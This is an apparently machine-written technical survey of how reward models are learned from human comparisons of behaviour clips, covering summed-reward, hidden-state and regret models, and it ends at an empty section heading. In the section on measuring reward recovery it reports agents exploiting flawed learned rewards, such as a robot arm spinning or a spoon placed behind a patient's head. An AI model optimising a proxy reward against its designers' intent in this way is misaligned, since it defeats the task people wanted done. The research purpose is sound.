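# Transformer models of human preferences over segments of behaviour

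## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour: the standard model up to 2021

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains machines from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of a robot, a simulated animal or a game-playing program and picks the one with the better behaviour. A neural network learns from hundreds or thousands of these choices to score behaviour, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge by watching but cannot define in a formula.

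Since 2017 the usual network has scored each moment of a clip without regard to what came before, then added up the scores. From 2022 several research groups replaced it with networks that take the whole clip as input, in order. The best known, which Kim, Park and colleagues presented in *Preference Transformer* (2023), uses the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It is hard to settle whether such networks get closer to what people wanted than the simple sum does, partly because there are several ways to measure closeness and they can give conflicting results.

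### States, actions and segments

At each time step $t$ in reinforcement learning, the agent, the program that acts, receives a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ (for example, the state might be the position and speed of every joint, and the action a torque for every joint). Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In the ordinary version of the problem, the environment then supplies a reward, a number $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. A reward $k$ steps away is usually multiplied by $\gamma^k$ in that sum, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

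In reinforcement learning, someone usually has to write the reward function. This is easy for running forward, where rewarding speed is enough, but hard for scrambling an egg, an example given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep networks, and later researchers build on their version or argue against it.

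Contractors compared segments of the agent's behaviour, which are short sequences of states and actions, shown as clips of one to two seconds. For each query, a pair of segments, they could prefer either one, call them equal, or say that the two could not be compared, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. An average query took three to five seconds. Clip length was a compromise, because longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and raters needed a while just to make sense of a very short one. *PAWS* (2026) still uses short fixed-length segments for much the same reason, since people's preferences over long trajectories (runs of behaviour) are hard to elicit reliably.

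Christiano and colleagues also used a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the task reward (the hand-written reward that comes with a benchmark) over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the task reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, and did better on one task. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward, using 900 queries in under an hour.

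### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

Write $\hat r$ for the network that maps one state and one action to a number. For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the model adds up $\hat r$ over each and turns the two totals into a probability that the judge prefers the first:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

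This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Training consists of changing the network's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

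$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

over all labelled queries. If the judge preferred the first segment, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; if the judge called them equal, both are one half.

For example, the network might give the three steps of one segment rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, a total of 2, and the three steps of another 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a total of 1. The totals differ by 1, so the model puts the probability that the judge prefers the first segment at $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the judge chooses the first, the loss on this query is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the judge chooses the second, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the network more.

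The slope of the loss with respect to each reward is $-(1-P)$, here $-0.27$, at all three steps of the preferred segment and $+0.27$ at all three steps of the rejected one. A single label therefore pushes the rewards at every step of a segment equally, even though the judge may have cared about only one moment.

### The two assumptions inside the sum

Kim and colleagues state two assumptions that most earlier work had taken for granted. The first is that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. The second is that people judge a segment by a sum of rewards in which every moment has equal weight. Later papers use the term "importance weight" for how much a moment's reward counts in the overall judgement, and the standard model fixes every weight at 1.

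Christiano and colleagues addressed both in footnotes. Their reward for Atari games depended on the last four observations instead of one, and they noted that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could handle rewards that depend on the whole sequence. They also noted that leaving out a discount means treating the judge as indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

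Equal weighting still allows some steps to matter more than others. If a fall matters ten times as much as an ordinary step, the network can give falls a reward ten times as large. But the model cannot express a weight that depends on the rest of the clip, as when a stumble bothers people more at the end than at the beginning.

The Markovian assumption has a cost that a small example makes exact. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a navigation task where treasure is worth something only to an agent that has already picked up a key, while the state records nothing but the agent's position. Shrink that task to a loop of four squares: key (K), path (P), treasure (T), another path (Q). The agent always steps clockwise. One segment starts at K and goes round once, so the agent takes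 the key and then the treasure. Another starts at T without a key, and the agent reaches the key too late. Both segments contain the same four state-action pairs, so

$$\hat r(K)+\hat r(P)+\hat r(T)+\hat r(Q) = \hat r(T)+\hat r(Q)+\hat r(K)+\hat r(P)$$

and the model gives 50%, whatever its parameters. A person would choose the first segment every time. The loss on such a query stays at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and its slope is zero, so neither more labels nor a bigger network will help.

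Discounting the sum breaks the tie, but for the wrong reason. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the key square and 0 elsewhere gives the first segment a total of 1 and the second 0.81. The model now leans towards the correct segment, but it has learned a reward that gives the treasure no value.

A better repair is to add "holds the key" to the state, after which a Markovian reward works again. But someone has to know in advance what information is missing from the state, which Early and colleagues call hidden state. Exact reorderings will also be rare in recordings of a real robot, where positions and speeds hardly ever repeat. So the example shows a limit on what the sum can represent, but not how often that limit arises in practice.

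In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that the limit is general by proving that for some environments and some orderings of trajectories, no Markovian reward produces returns in that order. They still focused on Markovian rewards, because these intuitively capture the immediate worth of a situation, and because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that it is unclear whether it is reasonable to try to learn rewards over histories. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) gave a learning guarantee for trajectory preferences with non-Markovian rewards, but they assumed known environment dynamics and a generalised linear model of the preferences, a much simpler setting than using a neural network to model preferences over a robot's behaviour.

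Most methods continued to model preferences using summed reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes most preference-based methods as closely following the 2017 framework while adding ways to save labels or improve the policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), however, proposes that people judge segments by regret, roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, instead of by summed reward.

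### Why many rewards fit the same choices

The segment with a total of 2 could have rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, but also 2, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 2. All three give the same 73% probability and the same loss. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which moments earned the preference, and a single label doesn't contain enough information to solve it. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) pointed out early, in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that people give feedback on trajectories, while the learner needs rewards for individual state-action pairs.

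If the middle moment turns up in many other preferred segments and its neighbours do not, the data will slowly single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how far this goes with unlimited data. If judges compare segments of every length, down to single steps, and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition (a state, an action and the state that follows).

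Comparisons of whole trajectories alone do not fully determine the reward. If $\Phi$ is any function over states that has the same value at every starting state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ changes no comparison, because the added terms cancel along each trajectory. This change, called potential shaping, is harmless for training because the best policies stay the same.

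Judges who never err are less informative, because the error rate shows how much better one segment is than another. A judge who always picks the segment with the higher total reward, like the scripted teacher of Christiano and colleagues, reveals only the order of the segments. Doubling every reward would then leave the labels unchanged. In environments with chance outcomes, the order alone may not be enough to find the best policy, since the agent has to weigh gambles.

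Real datasets are far from these ideal conditions. Segments usually have one fixed length, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the reward, because adding 10 to every step raises both totals by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. Real datasets also have hundreds of labels rather than infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues leave both limits on segment length and finite data to future work. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that with few labels, the choice among rewards that fit the data becomes arbitrary. The learned reward gives the right totals for the segments in the data but assigns the wrong credit to the steps within them, and the error appears when the agent combines those steps differently. For learning from fixed recordings, *Search-Based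 Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still finds that existing methods do little to analyse or solve the problem.

When the labels do not distinguish between two rewards, the network's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns. Two designs can therefore fit the same labels equally well and still reward the agent for quite different behaviour.

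### Three measures of reward recovery

Reward recovery means how closely a learned reward matches the intended one. Researchers measure it in three ways.

**Accuracy on unseen labels** is the share of queries held out of training for which the model gives the higher total reward to the segment that the judge preferred. Measuring it doesn't require a known reward, so it works with human judges. However, human error limits how high it can go. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, and if so, even a perfect model would agree with them only 95% of the time.

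A more serious problem is that a reward model can have high accuracy and still produce a useless reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 synthetic comparisons per task, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Simulated task | Accuracy on unseen labels | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
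|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 on average and the successful agent's behaviour 3.4, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the agent's training. The feeding task shows how such a fault arises. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so moving further along that axis almost always meant moving nearer to the mouth, in both the training and held-out labels. The network learned to reward distance along the axis, and so scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one in the mouth. Held-out labels come from the same recordings as the training labels, but an agent seeking a high score moves into states that those recordings don't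 cover.

Accuracy also tests only the total reward predicted for a segment, not the rewards for individual steps. In the key-and-treasure task, where the training labels were numerical returns rather than choices, Early and colleagues found that the recurrent network with the lowest error on totals (0.36, against 7.76 for a network without memory) had almost the same error on individual rewards as the memoryless network (0.010 against 0.011). For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that policy quality tends to rise with accuracy, but that policies differ considerably at similar accuracy.

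**Correlation with a known reward.** On a benchmark, one can compare the learned reward with the task reward at each step. Raw correlation is misleading because it penalises potential-based shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) convert both rewards to a standard form that cancels shaping, then compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ over a sample of transitions. Their distance, EPIC, is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

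The result depends on which transitions are sampled. EPIC can include physically impossible ones, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is unreliable on these because they were absent from its training data. EPIC as defined also does not apply to sequence models whose reward depends on history, because such a reward has no single value for a given transition. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects that people resort to reward learning precisely when they cannot write the reward down, which leaves no reference reward to correlate the learned one with.

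A learned reward is usually judged by the score of an agent trained on it. This is the most natural measure, since the aim is to end up with a good agent. Gleave and colleagues show that the score can be low for a correct reward, if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and high for a wrong one, if the mistake never affects what the agent does. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the network has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C instead of B.

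The dependence on the learning algorithm is especially strong in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without trying anything new. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in a popular collection of datasets with a constant or with zeros. For a one-legged hopping robot with data of medium quality, the agent scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the constant and 964 with zeros, over three runs each. In a medium-sized maze, the corresponding scores were 135, 31 and 35. A good score is therefore some evidence about the quality of the reward in the maze, but very little on the hopper.

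Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with random and even negated rewards, across several algorithms and dozens of datasets. They attribute this to pessimism. Offline algorithms avoid behaviour that the data does not cover, so if the recorded behaviour is mostly decent, the agent's behaviour will be too. They recommend training an agent on wrong rewards as a control. Without that control, a tie between two reward models may only reflect the dataset.

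The scripted teacher raises a separate problem for all three measures. It adds up a task reward, normally a Markovian one, with equal weights, so its labels satisfy both assumptions of the standard model by construction. If a network that processes the sequence does better than the sum on these labels, the advantage can't come from correcting those assumptions. Showing that people violate them requires human data.

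### Self-attention

To tell key-then-treasure from treasure-then-key, a network must let the score of one moment depend on other moments. Transformers do this with self-attention. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, each moment enters as a vector of numbers, to which the network adds a learned vector for its position in the segment. Learned linear maps then turn the sum into a query, a key and a value (these queries and keys are unrelated to queries to a judge or the key to the treasure). To produce an output for moment $i$, the network takes the inner product of $i$'s query with the key of each moment, and a softmax function converts these products into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, products of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values. In bidirectional attention the average runs over the whole segment, so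 the output for the first moment can depend on the last. Causal attention masks everything after $i$, so the output for $i$ depends only on moments up to and including $i$. With causal attention, the treasure square's output can depend on the key square only if the key came first, which is enough to break the tie at 50%. The Preference Transformer uses causal attention for the rewards and bidirectional attention for the importance weights.

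## Two explanations from 2022 of why summed rewards misfit human choices

A network that processes a whole clip in order is worth the extra complexity only if people's choices depend on something that a sum of separate rewards leaves out. In 2022, two groups proposed what that might be. Early and colleagues argued that earlier moments in a clip affect how a person judges later ones. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people judge the decisions in a clip by comparing them with the best ones available. Either could explain why summed rewards fit human choices badly, but only the first requires a reward model with a memory.

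### The psychology of looking back

Early and colleagues rely on two publications from 2000: an essay by Daniel Kahneman on evaluating experiences by their moments, and a paper by Dan Ariely and Ziv Carmon on how people summarise events. They cite Kahneman for the idea that people looking back on an experience don't simply add up its moments, because contrasts and recent events weigh more. They cite Ariely and Carmon for the idea that people also count what they expected to happen next.

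The best-known regularity of this kind is the peak-end rule. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on a lower-effort way for people to annotate their own emotions, describes it as a tendency to rate an experience by its most intense moment and its end instead of by its average. Suppose a viewer values the five moments of one clip at 2, 2, 8, 2 and 6, and the five moments of another at 5 each. The steady clip has the higher total, 25 against 20, but a viewer who goes by the average of the peak and the end prefers the uneven clip, by 7 to 5.

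This research is about people's own experiences, which are very different from a two-second clip of a walking robot. *PREFAB* cites a finding somewhat closer to judging clips, that the peak-end bias strongly affects annotations made in retrospect. In reward learning, Bewley and Lecue (2021) warned in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that judges may favour the later and more intense parts of a moving clip, and they showed videos side by side to limit such biases. This stops one clip from being fresher in memory than the other, but judges may still favour the end of each clip.

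Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, came closer to a test, using corrections instead of choices between clips. Their data contain 876 occasions when one of 120 people stopped and redirected a robot. They set out two assumptions about the robot's behaviour before an intervention: its value falls steadily until the person steps in, or its value climbs to a peak and then drops. They took the second from the peak-end rule. Comparisons between moments before the intervention helped predict when people would correct the robot. But both assumptions describe how value changes over time, not how heavily the peak or the last moment weighs in an overall judgement, so the peak-end rule is still a plausible guess for clips of agents.

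### A reward with a hidden state

Early and colleagues didn't build this rule, or any other particular bias, into their model. The return of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$\text{return}(\xi)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_t), \qquad h_t=\delta(h_{t-1},s_t,a_t)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. At every step the function $\delta$ computes a new $h$ from the old one and the current state and action, and $R$ then scores the step with the new $h$ as an extra input. Without $h$, this is the standard sum. In the key-and-treasure task, $h$ is 0 until the agent reaches the key and 1 from then on, and the treasure pays $h$ per step.

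The peak-end rule also fits this form if $h$ includes the peak so far and the latest moments. Each step's reward can be half of any rise in the peak plus half of the change in value since the previous moment, with both values starting at zero. The rewards for the uneven clip above are then 2, 0, 6, −3 and 2, which add up to the required 7. The fourth moment was worth 2 to the viewer but gets a reward of −3 because it was a drop from the 8 before it.

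The hidden state can represent something in the world that the recorded state omits, such as the key, or something in the judge's mind, such as a mood. The mathematics is the same either way, and Early and colleagues call the choice a matter of taste. In one of their examples, a judge at a gymnastics display can tell when one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, but the boundary is hard to define. In another, a holiday planner learns from star ratings, which may depend too much on a few memorable moments.

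The formula applies only if $h$ tracks events without influencing them. A key that also unlocked a door would violate this condition, because holding it would change where the agent could go.

When $h$ represents a bias, it is unclear whether an agent should cater to it. An agent trained on peak-end rewards, for example, would save its effort for one peak moment and the end. Early and colleagues leave this question to others, but they argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way, because without it the model would misinterpret the ratings.

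### Four networks and five tasks

The learner receives trajectories, each labelled with a single return, and has to find $R$, $\delta$ and a starting value of $h$ that minimise the squared error in predicting those returns. Early and colleagues noticed that this is a multiple instance learning problem, in which labels belong to bags of items instead of single items. For example, a pathologist might label a whole tissue slide as cancerous without marking the patches that show it. In the reward problem, the trajectory is an ordered bag, the steps are the items and the return is the label.

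Because of this match, they could start from existing designs. Three of their four networks contain an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory is a vector, which serves as $h$. Learned gates control what the LSTM keeps in this vector and what it overwrites. The table gives the networks' mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network | How it predicts the return | Error in return | Error in step rewards |
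|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless (the standard model) | Scores each step alone and adds up | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding LSTM | Predicts the return from the final hidden vector | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance LSTM | Predicts a reward from the hidden vector at each step and adds up | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Instance LSTM with skip connection | Does the same, but also feeds the current state and action straight to the output layers | 0.391 | 0.001 |

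The embedding LSTM doesn't produce step rewards, so Early and colleagues computed them afterwards by subtracting the return it predicts after $t-1$ steps from the return it predicts after $t$. The results were poor because the network hadn't been trained on these differences. The skip connection means the hidden vector doesn't have to store the current step as well as the past. The network with this connection did best on average across the five tasks, and its return error on Key was 0.391, compared with 7.764 for the memoryless network. The treasure gives a reward of 1 per step, so taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.6 and 2.8 treasure steps, respectively.

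In each task, the state omits something that affects the reward. Four tasks take place in a square, where the state is the agent's position and an episode lasts 100 steps. Besides Key, these are Timer, where the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that; Moving, where the treasure zone slides left and right; and Charger, where time spent in a charging zone raises the treasure's reward. The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of a landing craft, in which the craft has to sit on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover.

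Early and colleagues also tested the memoryless network on a toy problem in which the position of a switch determines the reward. The network did well when the data included the switch's position, so that memory should make no difference, but failed when the data showed only the button presses that flip the switch. In the main tasks, wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. They had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection network did as badly as the memoryless one did on clean labels, except in its step rewards on Timer.

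### Giving the agent the same memory

An accurate reward model isn't enough to train an agent on such a task. An agent that observes only its position can't choose correctly between the key and the treasure, because the right choice depends on whether it already has the key. Early and colleagues therefore ran the LSTM alongside the agent and appended its hidden vector to the state at every step.

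This makes the reward Markovian again, as adding "holds the key" to the state would, but nobody has to know in advance what the state is missing. The environment still determines the next position, $\delta$ computes the next $h$ from the current $h$, state and action, and $R$ depends on nothing else.

In the loop of four squares from the previous section, a 1 after a square now means that the agent holds the key there, and a 0 means that it does not. The clip that starts at the key contains K1, P1, T1 and Q1, while the clip that starts at the treasure contains T0, Q0, K1 and P1. Because these sets are different, the clips' total rewards can differ too. A reward of 1 on T1 and 0 elsewhere gives totals of 1 and 0, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the sensible choice a probability of 73% instead of 50%. A larger reward on T1 can bring that probability as close to 100% as needed to fit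 the labels.

Agents that received the true reward without the hidden state did poorly. Of the agents trained on learned rewards, those with the skip-connection network came closest to agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden state. They even did better on Timer and Lunar Lander, perhaps because the learned signals were easier to learn from. On Lunar Lander, only agents trained with this network hovered reliably, collecting about 200 points from hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTMs collected almost none. However, Early and colleagues evaluated only the best five of ten networks of each kind on this task, because most of the others had got stuck in training.

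These experiments show that a recurrent network can recover a dependence on history that the experimenters put into the labels. They don't test whether human labels contain such a dependence, because programs supplied every label. The labels were also returns, which are far more informative than a choice between two clips and hard for people to give. Early and colleagues restricted the hidden vector to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough, but nobody knows how many a human judge would require. Kim and colleagues tried a recurrent model on human comparisons a year later.

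Early and colleagues also considered transformers, which others had already used for multiple instance learning. Transformers seemed to them an unnatural fit because they pass information between steps and have no direct counterpart to a hidden state carried forward in time. This difference matters in practice because an LSTM produces a compact vector at each step that an agent can use as its memory, while a transformer does not. The objection is weaker for predicting choices, because causal attention gives a transformer the same access to earlier steps that $h$ provides.

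### Judging decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues instead object that a sum of rewards counts only what happens inside the clip and ignores the situations in which it starts and ends. They ask the reader to imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer the second.

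Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity if it has to begin with action $a$. The regret of a step is the difference, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum, and it replaces the total reward in the preference formula:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^1)-\text{regret}(\sigma^2)\right)}$$

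If chance plays no part, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and only the two ends and the rewards in between are left:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip, it drives two steps towards the destination. In another, it drives two steps away and picks up a coin that adds 1 and can be taken only once. The totals are −2 and −1, so the summed-reward model gives the first clip a 27% probability of being preferred. The best possible return from the start is −5, because the coin adds only 1 but requires a detour of four extra steps. The first clip ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-1-7)=3$. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 95% probability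 of being preferred.

When chance affects the outcome, the full version of regret doesn't count luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so the model predicts that people prefer a clip in which nobody buys one. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, and that training or how the question appears on screen can influence which they use.

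Regret also has a theoretical attraction. Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to yield −10 or +11. The risky action is better on average (+0.5), but it would be worse if the +11 were +9. A judge who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the choices don't reveal which action is better. Choices based on regret do reveal this, because the judge prefers the better action however it turns out. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, choices based on regret always determine the best policies, even if the judge never errs.

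### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each move gives −1 or −2 depending on the road surface, a coin gives +1 and a roadblock gives −1. After practising, each person judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

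The subjects had learned the reward function, so the researchers could use the true rewards to test which formula predicted the choices better. With one scaling factor fitted per model, the average loss on held-out preferences was 0.620 for summed reward and 0.573 for regret, compared with 0.693 for guessing. They also fitted a model with separate weights for the value of the start, the total reward and the value of the end, and its loss was 0.548. With the weight on total reward set to 1, its weights were 0.94 on the end and −0.53 on the start, compared with 1 and −1 for regret and 0 and 0 for summed reward. People therefore gave the value of a clip's end almost the full weight that regret assigns it, and the value of its start about half.

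Regret clearly predicts these choices better than summed reward, but none of these models predicts people well. A model that gave every choice a probability of 58% would have a loss of 0.548. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because every model has a loss of at least 0.69 on a pair that someone calls equal. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on clips drawn at random. The subjects had just been steering the van for profit over whole deliveries, which may have encouraged them to think beyond the end of the clip.

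Regret also helped in learning a reward from these choices. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal agents more often than summed reward did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always produced near-optimal agents, but summed reward did so only after Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of data solely to improve its results. On the first batch, it had produced agents worse than random.

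### When a network learns regret and calls it reward

Regret is also a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the current state and action. A standard memoryless network can therefore fit regret-based choices. It learns the negative of regret, known as the optimal advantage, which its trainers will mistake for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about the consequences of this error.

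In a deterministic environment, the advantage of a step is $r+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$. This is potential shaping, described in the previous section, with $V^*$ as the potential, so the optimal policies stay the same. The advantage would still match the task reward poorly step by step, because every optimal action has an advantage of zero. Comparisons between clips of equal length also don't determine a constant added to every score, which can cause failure in a task that ends at a goal. If the van's learned scores are all too high by more than the penalty for a step, it maximizes its total score by driving in circles and never arriving.

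The poor results for summed reward in the delivery study are good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but much weaker evidence that a standard reward network would fail on their choices. In the prediction test, Knox and colleagues fixed the rewards at their true values, so the summed model could not adapt. In the learning test, the reward was a weighted combination of six features of the game, which could not express that a square is valuable because it is near the destination. A neural network that takes the van's position as input could express this.

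### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Explaining choices by regret assumes that the judge knows the best action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often don't, and that helping such people is one reason to build AI systems. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure to its right as fast as possible. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it goes left. A learning algorithm that uses the true layout and models the judge as knowing it will infer that there is a large reward on the left.

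Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the judge's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits $V$ and the reward together, so the mistaken belief about the grid affects $V$ but not the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions: some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run, and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from it. Their model also recovers a suitable reward from people who actually judge by summed reward, whereas a summed-reward model generally learns the wrong reward from people who think ahead. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, share the concern about what judges know, and assume that judges estimate how the policy they are watching would continue.

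The human evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Subjects in the delivery study gave the start of a clip about half the weight that regret gives it, while the bootstrapped return gives it none. Knox and colleagues had also tried a model that adds the correct value of the end state to total reward, and it never learned better rewards from human choices than regret did. But those subjects had been taught how the game works, so the mistaken beliefs that Marklund and Van Roy designed their model to handle had little chance to affect their choices.

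### Changing the judges instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit a given formula. They used the delivery game again and, in each experiment, measured whether the formula predicted the influenced group's choices better than a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
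|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the formula, then judge the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the formula, then judge a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

For the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead had to say which path had better immediate outcomes, and another which path reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes instead shifted their preferences significantly towards regret.

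Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people got tired, since regret is laborious to calculate. There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, regret predicted the choices of untrained people better than summed reward predicted the choices of people trained to use it. This supports the 2022 result, though the two teams overlap and the groups were small.

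Closer conformity to the preference model didn't always improve the learned reward. People trained to use summed reward in the original game did so, but the rewards learned from their choices produced worse agents than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities that summed reward leaves even when people follow it faithfully.

These experiments make it harder to say which formula describes people in general. Most preference datasets are collected with one set of instructions and one wording of the question, and people might have made choices that fit a different formula if the question had been worded differently.

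### An observation that would separate them

Neither 2022 study could have produced evidence against the other's explanation. Early and colleagues had no human judges. In the other study's delivery game, the reward depends only on the van's position, since even the coins stay in place after the van passes. The game's three-step clips also leave little room for a peak or a strong finish to influence people's choices.

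A suitable test would keep the contents of a clip and change their order. For example, a crossroads in the delivery game could have two loops that lead out and back, one past a coin and the other past a roadblock. In one clip the van drives the coin loop first, and in the other it drives the roadblock loop first. Both clips start and end at the crossroads and contain the same steps, so their total reward, regret and bootstrapped return are identical, and all three models predict an even split. Someone who carries an impression forward may well choose the clip that ends with the coin loop. A consistent preference for that clip would be hard to explain without memory. Discounting would also break the tie, but in favour of the clip that reaches the coin early. Neither Early and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues ran such a test.

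One can test for regret by keeping the clip the same and moving the destination, so that the drive leads towards it in one version and away from it in the other. If people judged only the rewards in the clip, they would rate both versions equally. Similarly, in the existing delivery data, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more. This result counts against summed reward but can't rule out a hidden state, since Early and colleagues explicitly allow $h$ to include expectations about the future.

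The two explanations also lead to different predictions about reward networks trained on human labels. If people judge segments by regret and the recorded state is complete, a memoryless network can represent the necessary scores as well as a network that reads the sequence. If the sequence network still predicts the labels better, people's judgments of each step may depend on earlier steps. But the recordings may also have left out something the judges could see, or the larger network may have learned more from the same few labels.

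## How the Preference Transformer works, 2023

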